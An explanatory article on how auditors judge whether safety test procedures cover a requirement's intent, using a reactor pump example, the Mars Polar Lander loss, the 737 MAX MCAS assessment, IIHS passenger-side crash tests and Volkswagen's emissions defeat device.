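# How auditors check that test procedures cover the intent of a safety requirement, not only its wording

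## What is the difference between a requirement's words and its intent?

A safety requirement specifies what a system must do, or must never do, to prevent a particular harm. Engineers write such requirements for reactors, aircraft, spacecraft and cars, then write tests to check whether the finished system meets them. Someone other than the test's author usually has to judge whether the testing is adequate. Anyone in this role is an auditor, whether they are a government inspector, an outside assessor, or someone from a certification authority or the company's own quality department.

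The intent of a safety requirement is to prevent a particular hazard under particular conditions, and its wording may not fully express that. A test can match the wording exactly without checking that the hazard is prevented under those conditions.

### From a hazard to a line in a test record

In a boiling-water reactor, the fuel overheats if the water that cools it drains or boils off. Low water in the reactor vessel and high pressure in the drywell (the enclosure around the vessel) give early warning of this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model operating rules with a written rationale for each. According to the rationale in the NRC's *Primary Containment Isolation Instrumentation*, low water means that the ability to cool the fuel may be threatened, and high drywell pressure can mean that a pipe has broken. That rationale is for the valves that seal the containment,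 but emergency cooling uses the same two signals. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Instrumentation*, a table from one plant's rules, lists them separately under the system that sprays water onto the core. The level signal has a limit of −113 inches and four surveillance requirements, which are demands for periodic testing. The pressure signal has a limit of 1.84 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure and three surveillance requirements.

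In a simplified, invented requirement of the same kind, a standby pump "shall start automatically on low water level or high pressure". The hazard is loss of cooling. The intent covers both a slow leak, which lowers the level without raising the pressure, and a burst pipe, which can raise the pressure before the level has dropped far.

A test case is one set of inputs and conditions with the result expected from them. In this one, the author sets both the low-level and high-pressure signals on and expects the pump to start. A test procedure turns the test case into written steps for carrying it out and judging the result. The checklist in NASA's *Software Test Procedures* includes the requirement being tested, the preconditions, the inputs, the instructions, the expected results with their assumptions, and the criteria for evaluating the results. NASA also wants traceability, meaning recorded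 links from each requirement to its tests and back.

The acceptance criterion is the observation that counts as a pass. For the pump, it might be "running at full speed within ten seconds". American rules on leak tests of reactor containments, in the unofficial copy at CustomsMobile, define acceptance criteria as the standard for establishing the "functional acceptability" of the containment as a barrier to leakage. This definition ties the criterion to the job the equipment has to do, but a criterion copied from last year's procedure may no longer reflect that job.

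The recorded result comes last: "Pump started in six seconds. Pass." In an older edition of its software handbook, NASA tells testers to also record any aspect of the requirement that they could not fully verify because of the test's design. The pump's sheet has no such note.

But the pump's high-pressure contact, the switch that should close when the pressure signal arrives, is broken. The two contacts are wired in parallel, so either one can start the pump by closing. With both signals on, the level contact alone starts the pump as expected. Only high pressure with a normal water level would expose the fault, and the procedure does not include that combination. After a real pipe break, the pump would not start until the water level had also fallen, so the plant would lose the early start that the pressure signal was meant to provide.

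This is a false pass, a result of "pass" for a system that does not achieve the requirement's intent. It can happen even when the tester is careful. As best practices, NASA's handbook lists writing test cases that address several related requirements and ordering tests to keep setup effort low. NASA also recommends several test cases for each requirement, with more for the more critical ones. The pump's tester followed the advice on saving effort but missed the advice to write several test cases for each requirement. The NRC has described similar gaps in real surveillance procedures, which left parts of safety circuits untested.

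### Verification and validation

Engineers use the terms verification and validation for the questions that an auditor could ask about the pump. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement, and validation as proof that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Engineers can do either by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. In verification they compare the product with the approved set of requirements, while in validation they compare it with the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the system and in what surroundings. The usual slogans are "are we building the system right?" for verification and "are we building the right system?" for validation. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst,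 Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) applies the first to aircraft software.

On paper, the pump procedure does well as verification, because there is one "shall" statement and the test that cites it passed. NASA's *Requirements Validation* lists the number of requirements tested so far against the total as one metric, and a project using it would count the pump's requirement as done. Validation would start from the accidents, so someone would have to work out what the pump does when a pipe has burst but the level is still normal. The test record contains nothing about that case.

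The vocabulary is less settled than the slogans suggest. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, describes how a working group on the approval of aircraft systems deliberately kept the words "requirements", "verification" and "validation" out of its central statements. Different fields define these words in conflicting ways, and people tend to ignore a written definition of a term they think they already know. The group wrote down three properties instead:

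- Intent: the record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need. Safety staff and regulators count among the stakeholders.
- Correctness: the product does what the record specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions, abnormal ones included.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

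A product can have Correctness but lack Intent when it does exactly what its specification describes and the specification is wrong. Some engineers would not call that a failure, because they reserve the word for departures from the specification. According to Holloway, people in aviation do call it a failure. The properties are not official guidance. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a later NASA paper, lists the belief that they introduce fundamentally new concepts as a misconception.

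The pump fails the requirement's wording as well as its intent, so it isn't an example of a bad specification. "Low water level or high pressure" includes high pressure alone, and the pump does nothing on high pressure alone. The test, however, did produce an occasion on which "low level or high pressure" was true and the pump started, and the requirement doesn't specify how many such occasions are enough, or which ones. Intent can therefore be lost between the need and the written requirement, or between the written requirement and the test, and the verification record can look tidy in either case.

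Holloway defines what the stakeholders need as a shared understanding in people's heads, and the working group assumes that the stakeholders know enough to express it. An auditor cannot compare a test procedure with an unwritten understanding, so the purpose has to be recorded separately from the requirement. The NRC's rationale for its operating rules is a good example of such a record. Anyone who reads there that high drywell pressure can mean a broken pipe has a reason to ask for a test of that signal alone, which the sentence about the pump does not provide.

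### Four combinations

The table classifies the possible outcomes of a pump test. "Wording" means whether the behaviour the tester observes satisfies the requirement as written, and "intent" means whether the pump would prevent the hazard.

| Wording | Intent | The pump | The result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| met | met | starts on each signal alone, and delivers water | a correct pass |
| met | not met | starts when both signals arrive together; the pressure contact is broken | a false pass |
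| not met | met | never "starts", because it runs all the time | a false fail |
| not met | not met | starts on neither signal | a correct fail |

A test can give a false pass even when it covers the broken part. *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)*, by the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of a damaged cooling system for the room that houses an emergency diesel generator. Workers test it in January, when it is 18°F outside and the equipment in the room is switched off. The room stays a degree or two below the limit in the procedure, which satisfies the wording but is very weak evidence about a summer day with the generator running.

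Like the weather, the condition of the equipment can make a test result misleading. Suppose a technician frees and greases a sticking valve just before its periodic test. The valve passes, but nobody learns whether it would have moved if an accident had happened before the maintenance. The NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), which contains instructions for its plant inspectors, calls this "unacceptable preconditioning", meaning a change to the physical condition of equipment, before or during a test, that alters how it performs and so produces an acceptable result.

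The false fail in the table comes from a designer who replaces the standby pump with one that runs continuously at full flow. The new pump cannot start on low level because it never stops, so a tester who follows the wording has to fail it, even though cooling never lapses. An auditor who wants to accept this design has extra work to do, since constant running may bring its own hazards, such as a motor that wears out before an accident happens.

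The NRC has a workable way of handling equipment that misses its criterion but may still be good enough. A surveillance requirement counts as met only when the results satisfy the acceptance criteria, so the equipment still fails the test. The plant can then make an engineering case that the equipment is fit for service, and the inspector judges whether that case is an acceptable basis for declaring it operable again. This seems better than letting the tester decide on the spot that the intent was met, because the argument about intent is in writing and others can dispute it.

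### Who the auditors are and what they get to see

The NRC budgets 181 to 207 hours a year at most American reactor sites for inspecting 34 to 47 samples of testing and maintenance, or about five hours a sample. Plant staff run the tests, and inspectors verify them "by witnessing surveillance tests and/or reviewing the test data". The instructions emphasize observation in the field. Inspectors can review the procedure, the completed data, the calibration of the measuring instruments, the maintenance work orders and the design documents behind the acceptance criteria.

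Several items on the inspectors' list concern a requirement's intent. Test conditions should be as close as practical to those of the accident that the plant's design has to withstand. Leak tests should apply pressure to a valve from the same direction as an accident would. When a plant relies on several tests to satisfy one requirement, the inspector checks that together they cover the requirement's full scope. Under another NRC inspection procedure, the inspector reads the test procedure before the test to check that it adequately verifies the important aspects of the equipment's performance.

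An inspector who objected to the pump procedure could also cite written text. One plant licence in the NRC's files defines a logic system functional test as a test of all relays and contacts in a circuit, from the sensor to the device it activates, to ensure that components are operable "per design intent". Under that phrase, it would not be enough for the plant to show that both contacts received a signal, because sending a signal to a contact does not show whether it works.

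Aviation authorities work further from the hardware. For software in the most critical class, Hayhurst and colleagues set out six steps for an assessor to review the developer's records after the tests have been run. The steps start with the verification plans, move through tool data, test cases, procedures and checklists, and end with the test results and the developer's explanations of failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration also authorises delegates, who may be private engineers or units inside a manufacturer, to make some of these findings on its behalf. They judge much the same records, often while the manufacturer pays them.

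Independent assessors are outsiders to the project, and what they can demand depends on the contract or programme that brings them in. According to NASA, assessors in its independent verification and validation programme for software have to ensure that requirements are correct, complete and testable, that they will meet users' needs in normal and abnormal conditions, and that no unintended features come in. This remit has more to do with intent than the others described here, and it applies early, when a bad requirement is still easy to change.

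Internal quality staff have the easiest access but are the least independent. At NASA they are the software assurance staff, who confirm that testing has shown the software will work as expected in the customer's environment. Their evidence can be a test report, a checklist entry, meeting minutes, a short email, or a signature for an activity they witnessed. A signature on the pump's test sheet would be honest evidence that the pump started. NASA's handbook also recommends impartial witnesses and testers from outside the design team. These can reduce bias, but they don't fix a procedure that raises both signals at once.

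Most of these people spend more time on documents than on tests, and hardly any of them operate the equipment. They can still find gaps in a test by reading its procedure. A reader can notice that one step switches on both signals together, which a witness who sees the pump start may miss. Neither can tell from this that the contact is broken. To find that out, someone has to raise the high-pressure signal alone. An auditor who doubts the procedure itself can have a fault introduced deliberately to see whether the test catches it.

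## How does a requirement's purpose get lost before it reaches the test?

The invented pump had one requirement and one test procedure. On a spacecraft or an airliner, engineers first write requirements for the whole system, then turn them into narrower requirements for each part, and write tests for the parts from those. They call this flow-down. Whoever writes the last test may know only what the documents still contain about the original hazard.

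A Mars lander probably crashed in 1999, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, after tests had missed the purpose of the requirements. The gaps in those tests can be explained without cheating, where a product is designed to beat its test, which is a separate problem.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999. Spaceflight Now reported that it stopped transmitting, as planned, just before it entered the atmosphere, and that NASA never heard from it again. Because there were no data from the descent, a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, had to work from designs, old test records and new tests. It published its reconstruction in March 2000 in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*.

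The lander had three legs, which unfolded about 1,500 metres up while the craft still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because otherwise the lander could tip over, and for the same reason a signal from one leg was enough. Unfortunately, the jolt of a leg unfolding could also set off its sensor for a few milliseconds. JPL's reconstruction runs like this:

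1. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. When two readings in a row show touchdown, it sets a marker for that leg to "true".
2. A leg unfolds and its sensor gives a false signal. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always spans two readings. One of 10 to 20 milliseconds may do so, depending on the timing, and a shorter one never does.
3. The leg settles and the sensor returns to normal, but the marker stays "true" because no line of code resets it.
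4. About a minute later, the radar detects that the lander is 40 metres up. The software now checks for faulty sensors and rejects any that shows touchdown. The sensor on the jolted leg is reading correctly again, so it passes.
5. From this point the software can shut down the engines. It has a "true" marker and a healthy sensor for the same leg, so it does.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres a second when the engines stopped. JPL gives the impact speed as 22 metres a second in one passage and about 20 in another. Starting at 13 metres a second, a 40-metre fall in Martian gravity would end at about 21.5. JPL's board expected the impact to destroy the craft.

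The software fault is certain, but nobody can confirm that it destroyed the lander. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister craft, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. In the first run, one leg produced a false signal that would have stopped the engines, and in the second, two legs did. The JPL board concluded that early shutdown was likely if the lander was still working when it began its final descent. The separate Mars Program Independent Assessment Team called early shutdown the most probable cause of the loss. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes the board considered plausible, including loss of control and ground conditions beyond what the lander could handle.

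### The missing sentence

The project had a requirement that should have prevented this. A system-level document from September 1996 required the designers to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, "to keep processor demand constant". Sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused trouble on other missions. The document also specified that "use of the touchdown sensor data shall not begin until 12 meters" above the surface, which the project later raised to 40 metres.

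The software team worked from its own specification. The table sets the two documents side by side, in paraphrase.

| System requirement | Software specification |
| --- | --- |
| Read each sensor 100 times a second, starting before entry | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Do not use the data until 12 metres above the surface | (nothing) |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore it if it seems to have failed | Once shutdown is possible, mark a sensor as bad if two readings in a row show touchdown |
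| Take two readings in a row from one sensor as touchdown | Take two readings in a row from any one good sensor as touchdown |

According to JPL, the missing sentence was meant to guard against failed sensors and false signals. It mentioned neither, so its purpose was already lost before the sentence was left out. The board thought the omission may have led the designers to let the marker change early and to see no need to reset it. The omission also affected the project's unit tests, which exercise one piece of software at a time, because they were meant to verify stated software requirements and this was no longer one of them. The list of requirements for system testing left it out too.

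The instruction to start reading the sensors early included its reason, and the designers followed it. The limit that made early reading safe had no written rationale like those the NRC publishes with its operating rules.

Restoring the sentence might not have been enough. The software never ordered a shutdown above 40 metres, so a designer could have taken "use" to mean acting on the data and considered the requirement met. JPL's board suspected that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have wrongly assumed that the 40-metre limit already dealt with them. A requirement to ignore signals caused by the legs unfolding would have been much harder to misread. The board thought that a unit test would have caught the fault if the software specification had included such a requirement.

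Some people on the project knew about the false signals, but JPL's report is inconsistent about who. One passage describes the behaviour as understood, while a later one says the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of it. Most likely, only the mechanical engineers knew. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers at Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, met to go through the touchdown code. The engineer responsible for the sensor was not there, and nobody considered the signal.

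### Tests that passed

The project had another chance to find the fault on 4 June 1998, when it unfolded the legs on the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. The sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the software received no signals from them. Technicians then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, and the software did not detect that either. After the wiring was corrected, the technicians pushed on the footpads again and the software detected touchdown, but they did not repeat the leg unfolding.

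Pushing on a footpad tests whether the software detects a real landing, but not whether it ignores a false landing signal, which was the part of the test that the wiring error had spoiled. JPL's board said only that a rerun "might have" exposed the fault.

Another test gave the engineers some unwarranted confidence. They simulated a sensor stuck in the "touchdown" position, and the software correctly rejected it and waited for a real landing. The software checks for faults at 40 metres, when a stuck sensor is still giving its false signal. Nobody tested an intermittent signal, such as the brief one from an unfolding leg, which ends before that check.

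The team ran the descent sequence more than 100 times in a ground laboratory before the landing, with over half of those runs in the last two months, but never found the touchdown fault. JPL reasonably cites the runs as evidence that the computer would not reset itself on the way down.

A test engineer eventually found the fault by accident on the 2001 lander. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early in a run, noticed his mistake and let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down too soon. The programmers fixed the fault with one line of code that reset the marker.

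The board found a similar gap in how the lander handled a broken radio receiver. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup if it received no commands for a set time. But after landing, the software would not start counting until it had received a command on the surface. If the receiver had failed during the descent, the count would never have started. Several tests continued past the simulated landing, but in each one the testers set up the fault by sending the lander commands, which a real receiver failure would have blocked. This fault was less dangerous than the one in the touchdown code because a timed sequence a few days later could have made the switch in some cases.

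### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions, they pushed the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. The wing stalls if this angle gets too high. Boeing responded partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS could act on a high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor.

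On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, and all 346 people on board died.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and classified this hazard as "major", meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. The more serious classes are "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and a hazard's class determines how much protection the design must have. Boeing checked the classification by having pilots experience the fault in an engineering simulator.

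According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made the simulated stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt heavier forces on the control column and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response regardless of what had caused the activation.

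One test can't cover every cause, because the alerts in the cockpit depend on the cause. A false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and brought up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots on both accident flights faced all of these alerts, but the pilots in Boeing's simulator did not, because Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor.

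### Four seconds

Boeing's assessment also depended on assumptions about pilots, which it based on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It assumed they would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force immediately and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes the timing behind these assumptions. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA set up with members from NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. FAA guidance often allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome.

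The FAA wrote this guidance to tell test pilots how long to wait before responding to a fault in test flights, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seemed to be using the figures to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. Unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The panel found no studies that supported the guidance, but it did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second.

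Pilots had little chance to learn about MCAS beforehand, because the description of it came out of the draft operating manual during certification.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault and landed safely. The captain switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. Pilots could therefore handle the fault, but this crew did so only after MCAS had activated several times. The NTSB concluded from preliminary information that the pilots' responses differed among this flight and the two accident flights, and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. On the flight that crashed, there were more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes. Boeing had concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would retrim the aircraft after each.

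### Nobody assessed MCAS as a whole

The safety analysis did not consider the sensor and the software together, although both played a part in the accidents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread the analyses over several documents and reused parts of its work on the previous 737 without evaluating them sufficiently.

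Boeing's analysis of sensor failures is one example. Its engineers had looked only at the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. They already rated that combination as catastrophic, so they saw no reason to update the analysis when MCAS was added. But MCAS had made a milder failure much more dangerous, because one false reading could now move the stabilizer. The worst-case analysis didn't cover that failure.

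The certification rules made the same oversight more likely. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer has to assess whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. Boeing hadn't changed the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS didn't affect them, so they fell into neither category, even though they affected MCAS. The panel recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the process.

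MCAS also changed after its safety assessment. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. The assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. But according to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after deciding on the low-speed change in March 2016, and kept the same classification. That work may not have been recorded in the documents the panel saw. The NTSB also found that none of Boeing's simulator tests had evaluated the combined effect of the alerts.

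### Following the rules and breaking them

Much of this broke no rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding that the MAX could be certified as a version of the existing 737, and for choosing which regulations applied to it. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the regulations and with FAA guidance. The guidance gave no clear direction on what to do about several alerts at once, so an auditor who compared the assumptions with it would have had to pass them.

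Boeing also departed from other commitments it had made. Its instructions for safe design called for removing a hazard, or protecting against it in the design, before relying on pilots, but for MCAS it relied on pilots first. Boeing had also chosen to follow an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, and the FAA had agreed to its process. The panel found numerous instances in which that process fell short of the guideline's objectives, including requirements that nobody could trace. Departing from a company procedure or a voluntary guideline is not the same as breaking the law.

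The position is less clear for a regulation on equipment that pilots use, which requires the manufacturer to show that pilots can work safely with each system "individually and in combination" with others. That wording covers what the simulator tests left out. The aircraft's certificate listed the regulation as if it applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing applied it only in part and never identified MCAS as something that had to comply. The panel also suspected that MCAS and related functions might count as a system for identifying stalls. If so, their vulnerability to a single failure would not meet FAA guidance. The panel asked the FAA to look into this but did not conclude that there was a violation.

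A regulator can enforce a rule that a company has broken, but if the company followed the rule and people still died, someone has to change the rule. The assumption about pilots' reactions is mainly a problem of the second kind. Some of Boeing's engineers told the panel that they worked to meet individual requirements "without necessarily having an appreciation for the overall safety-based reasons" behind them. Engineers who work that way can produce a complete compliance record and still miss the hazard.

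### What an auditor could have noticed

An auditor could have found some of these gaps without knowing about the accidents. As engineers passed one Mars Polar Lander requirement down to the software team, they lost first the reason for it and then the requirement itself. An auditor who compared the system requirements with the software specification could have seen that the sentence was missing, even without knowing about the false signals. Tracing requirements to tests is a systematic way of making this comparison. An auditor who read the record of the June 1998 test would also have had reason to ask why nobody unfolded the legs again after correcting the wiring.

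The revision letters on the MCAS documents offered a similar clue, since the safety assessment was two revisions behind the certified version. But Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so the low-speed change needed no new assessment. An auditor who spotted the mismatch might well have accepted that reasoning, because it is harder to judge whether a mismatch matters than to notice it.

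The four-second assumption was also open to challenge. According to the NTSB, a joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". An auditor could therefore have asked for evidence that airline pilots reacted that quickly. That would have taken some nerve, because it meant questioning guidance that the industry had used for decades on aircraft with a very good safety record.

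Anyone checking the simulator test needed to ask what could make the stabilizer move like that and what else the pilots would notice if it did, and they needed the right documents to find out. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers, so someone inside Boeing had a much better chance of seeing the problem. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but it formed that view after two crashes and nobody can test it.

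Hindsight is most misleading about the 1997 leg test. To see the danger, an auditor would have had to connect a signal lasting a few hundredths of a second with a marker that the software never reset. Before the loss, that signal was one oddity in a large test programme. Even when JPL's board was investigating the loss of the spacecraft, the fault came to light through an engineer's mistake with a button. It would be fair to blame an auditor for overlooking the unrepeated test in 1998, but much less fair to blame one for failing to predict the crash from the leg test a year earlier.

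## What happens when a product is designed to pass the test?

The Mars Polar Lander team lost the purpose of a requirement by accident. A manufacturer that knows how a test will run can also design its product around the test, and the product may then protect people only under the test's conditions. Some of the clearest measurements of this problem come from car crashes.

### Seven small SUVs

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American non-profit organisation funded by car insurers. It crashes new cars, rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards to the best. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which 25% of a car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. This imitates a crash in which the front corner of a car strikes a tree, a pole or another car. The test is difficult because the impact bypasses most of the car's main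 front structure.

By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. But Mays reported in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* (2015) that IIHS engineers had noticed some cars had extra structure only on the left, so they ran the crash test on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results for seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side.

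The passenger-side ratings in the table are provisional because IIHS did not yet officially rate that side. Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. More intrusion makes serious injury more likely.

| Vehicle | Do the two sides look alike? | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver-side crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | yes | good | slightly weaker structure |
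| 2015 Buick Encore | yes | acceptable | almost identical structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between the front airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | yes | acceptable | slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | yes | acceptable | substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | yes | marginal | substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | no | marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
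| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | no | poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

The engineers removed the bumper covers and other outer parts, then judged whether each car looked symmetrical. Both cars that looked asymmetrical did badly. Of the five that looked symmetrical, only three held up about equally well on both sides. IIHS thought that Subaru and Mazda had probably strengthened the driver's side with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness, which isn't visible from outside. An auditor could therefore use a visual inspection to identify a suspicious car, but not to confirm that a car protects both sides equally.

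IIHS said that normal variation between crashes could explain the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V. Cars are also never perfectly symmetrical, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. A thirteen-inch difference is much harder to explain in either way.

IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger side in its older moderate overlap test, which involves 40% of the car's width. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that manufacturers sell many models worldwide and that testers in right-hand-drive countries run the moderate overlap crash on the other side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap crash. The RAV4 was thus far weaker on the right only in the crash that nobody had been testing on that side. Two cars are a small sample, but the results are good evidence that the tests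 had shaped the design.

### What IIHS had encouraged

IIHS contributed to manufacturers' focus on the driver's side. It tested that side because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said of the manufacturers' approach that "we encouraged them to do that in the short term", if it meant improving more vehicles quickly. Its spokesman told Mays that some manufacturers had needed a "Band-Aid" for cars they designed before the test existed. IIHS didn't want to discourage that, but it expected equal protection on both sides once a manufacturer redesigned the whole car.

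This trade-off seems defensible because drivers gained protection sooner, and the study did not show that passengers were worse off than before the reinforcement. But a buyer could easily take a "good" rating to cover both front seats, and more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

The manufacturers provided little clarification when asked. Honda told Mays that it designed both sides to provide the same level of protection, and the CR-V's later results were broadly consistent with that. Toyota declined to comment because the information was proprietary. GM, Nissan and Ford did not reply.

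IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its 2018 top award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side crash test* (2017) reports that one of the other three cars was acceptable and two were marginal. None had a marginal or poor structure, and the main weakness was now the airbags. Mueller thought some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention since the 2016 study. That is plausible, but these were newer cars of a different type, so the two groups can't be cleanly compared as before and after. The Mazda 6 still had 9 inches of intrusion on the passenger side, compared with 5 on the driver's side.

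Old designs also stayed on sale. The Ford Escape earned a poor passenger-side rating in 2018. Ford had reinforced only the driver's side for the 2017 model year, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests*.

### Volkswagen's two modes

A RAV4 has the same steel on the road as in the laboratory, whereas Volkswagen built diesel cars that behaved differently during tests.

The US Clean Air Act limits emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) to protect health and the environment. Before selling a model, a manufacturer must send the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the results of a published test. The car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets it drive in place, and follows a fixed pattern of speeds called a drive cycle. The manufacturer must also describe and justify every device that can turn the emission controls up or down. A device that weakens them in normal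 driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the vehicle from damage, is a "defeat device", and EPA won't certify a car that has one. The law's wording therefore covered driving on ordinary roads, which the standard test did not measure.

In a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen described how it had designed diesel cars to pass US emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers were developing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that the engine could not meet the NOx limits due in 2007 and still attract enough buyers. So the engineers wrote software that recognised the standard drive cycles and switched the car into a mode that met the limits during a test. On the road, the car ran in another mode and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 a supervisor told them to carry on and, in substance,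 not to get caught.

In 2012 Volkswagen's engineers were investigating hardware failures in customers' cars. They suspected that the software had kept the cars in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check of the steering wheel's angle, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars through an update that it presented to customers and regulators as an improvement.

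### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation whose project exposed the discrepancy, had wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, according to CAFEE (2019), a presentation by the West Virginia University centre that did the measuring. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads.

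On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens. On a laboratory dynamometer, the same cars averaged 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre respectively, below the limit of roughly 0.043. The first car therefore emitted about 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory.

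The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and started the road tests with warm engines. Emissions are usually higher from a cold start, so this should have lowered the road results. They also warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars.

The figures were strong evidence that the laboratory result did not reflect how the cars performed on the road, but much weaker evidence of cheating. The third car met the limit on every route except the hilly one, where it reached about ten times the limit, so hills can evidently make a great difference. One of the Volkswagens also stayed below the limit on flat stretches of a long motorway trip with the cruise control on, though it averaged six times the limit over the whole trip.

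Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty. When the California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked about the discrepancy, Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. CARB asked more detailed questions and ran more tests. Regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, more than 15 months after the university had submitted its report.

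On 25 September, EPA (2015) warned manufacturers in a one-page letter that it might test any car under driving cycles and conditions that "may reasonably be expected" in normal use. It already had this power under an existing regulation, which it cited. EPA official Chris Grundler said of the manufacturers, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

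In March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, told CARB that their larger 3.0-litre engines did not share the problem, and CARB approved the cars the next day. On 2 November, EPA accused Volkswagen of putting a defeat device in those engines too. EPA credited the new tests with leading directly to the accusation, in an announcement republished by ScienceBlog. Volkswagen denied the accusation that day, but Audi conceded the point on 19 November. By then, the regulators had the advantage of knowing what sort of software to look for.

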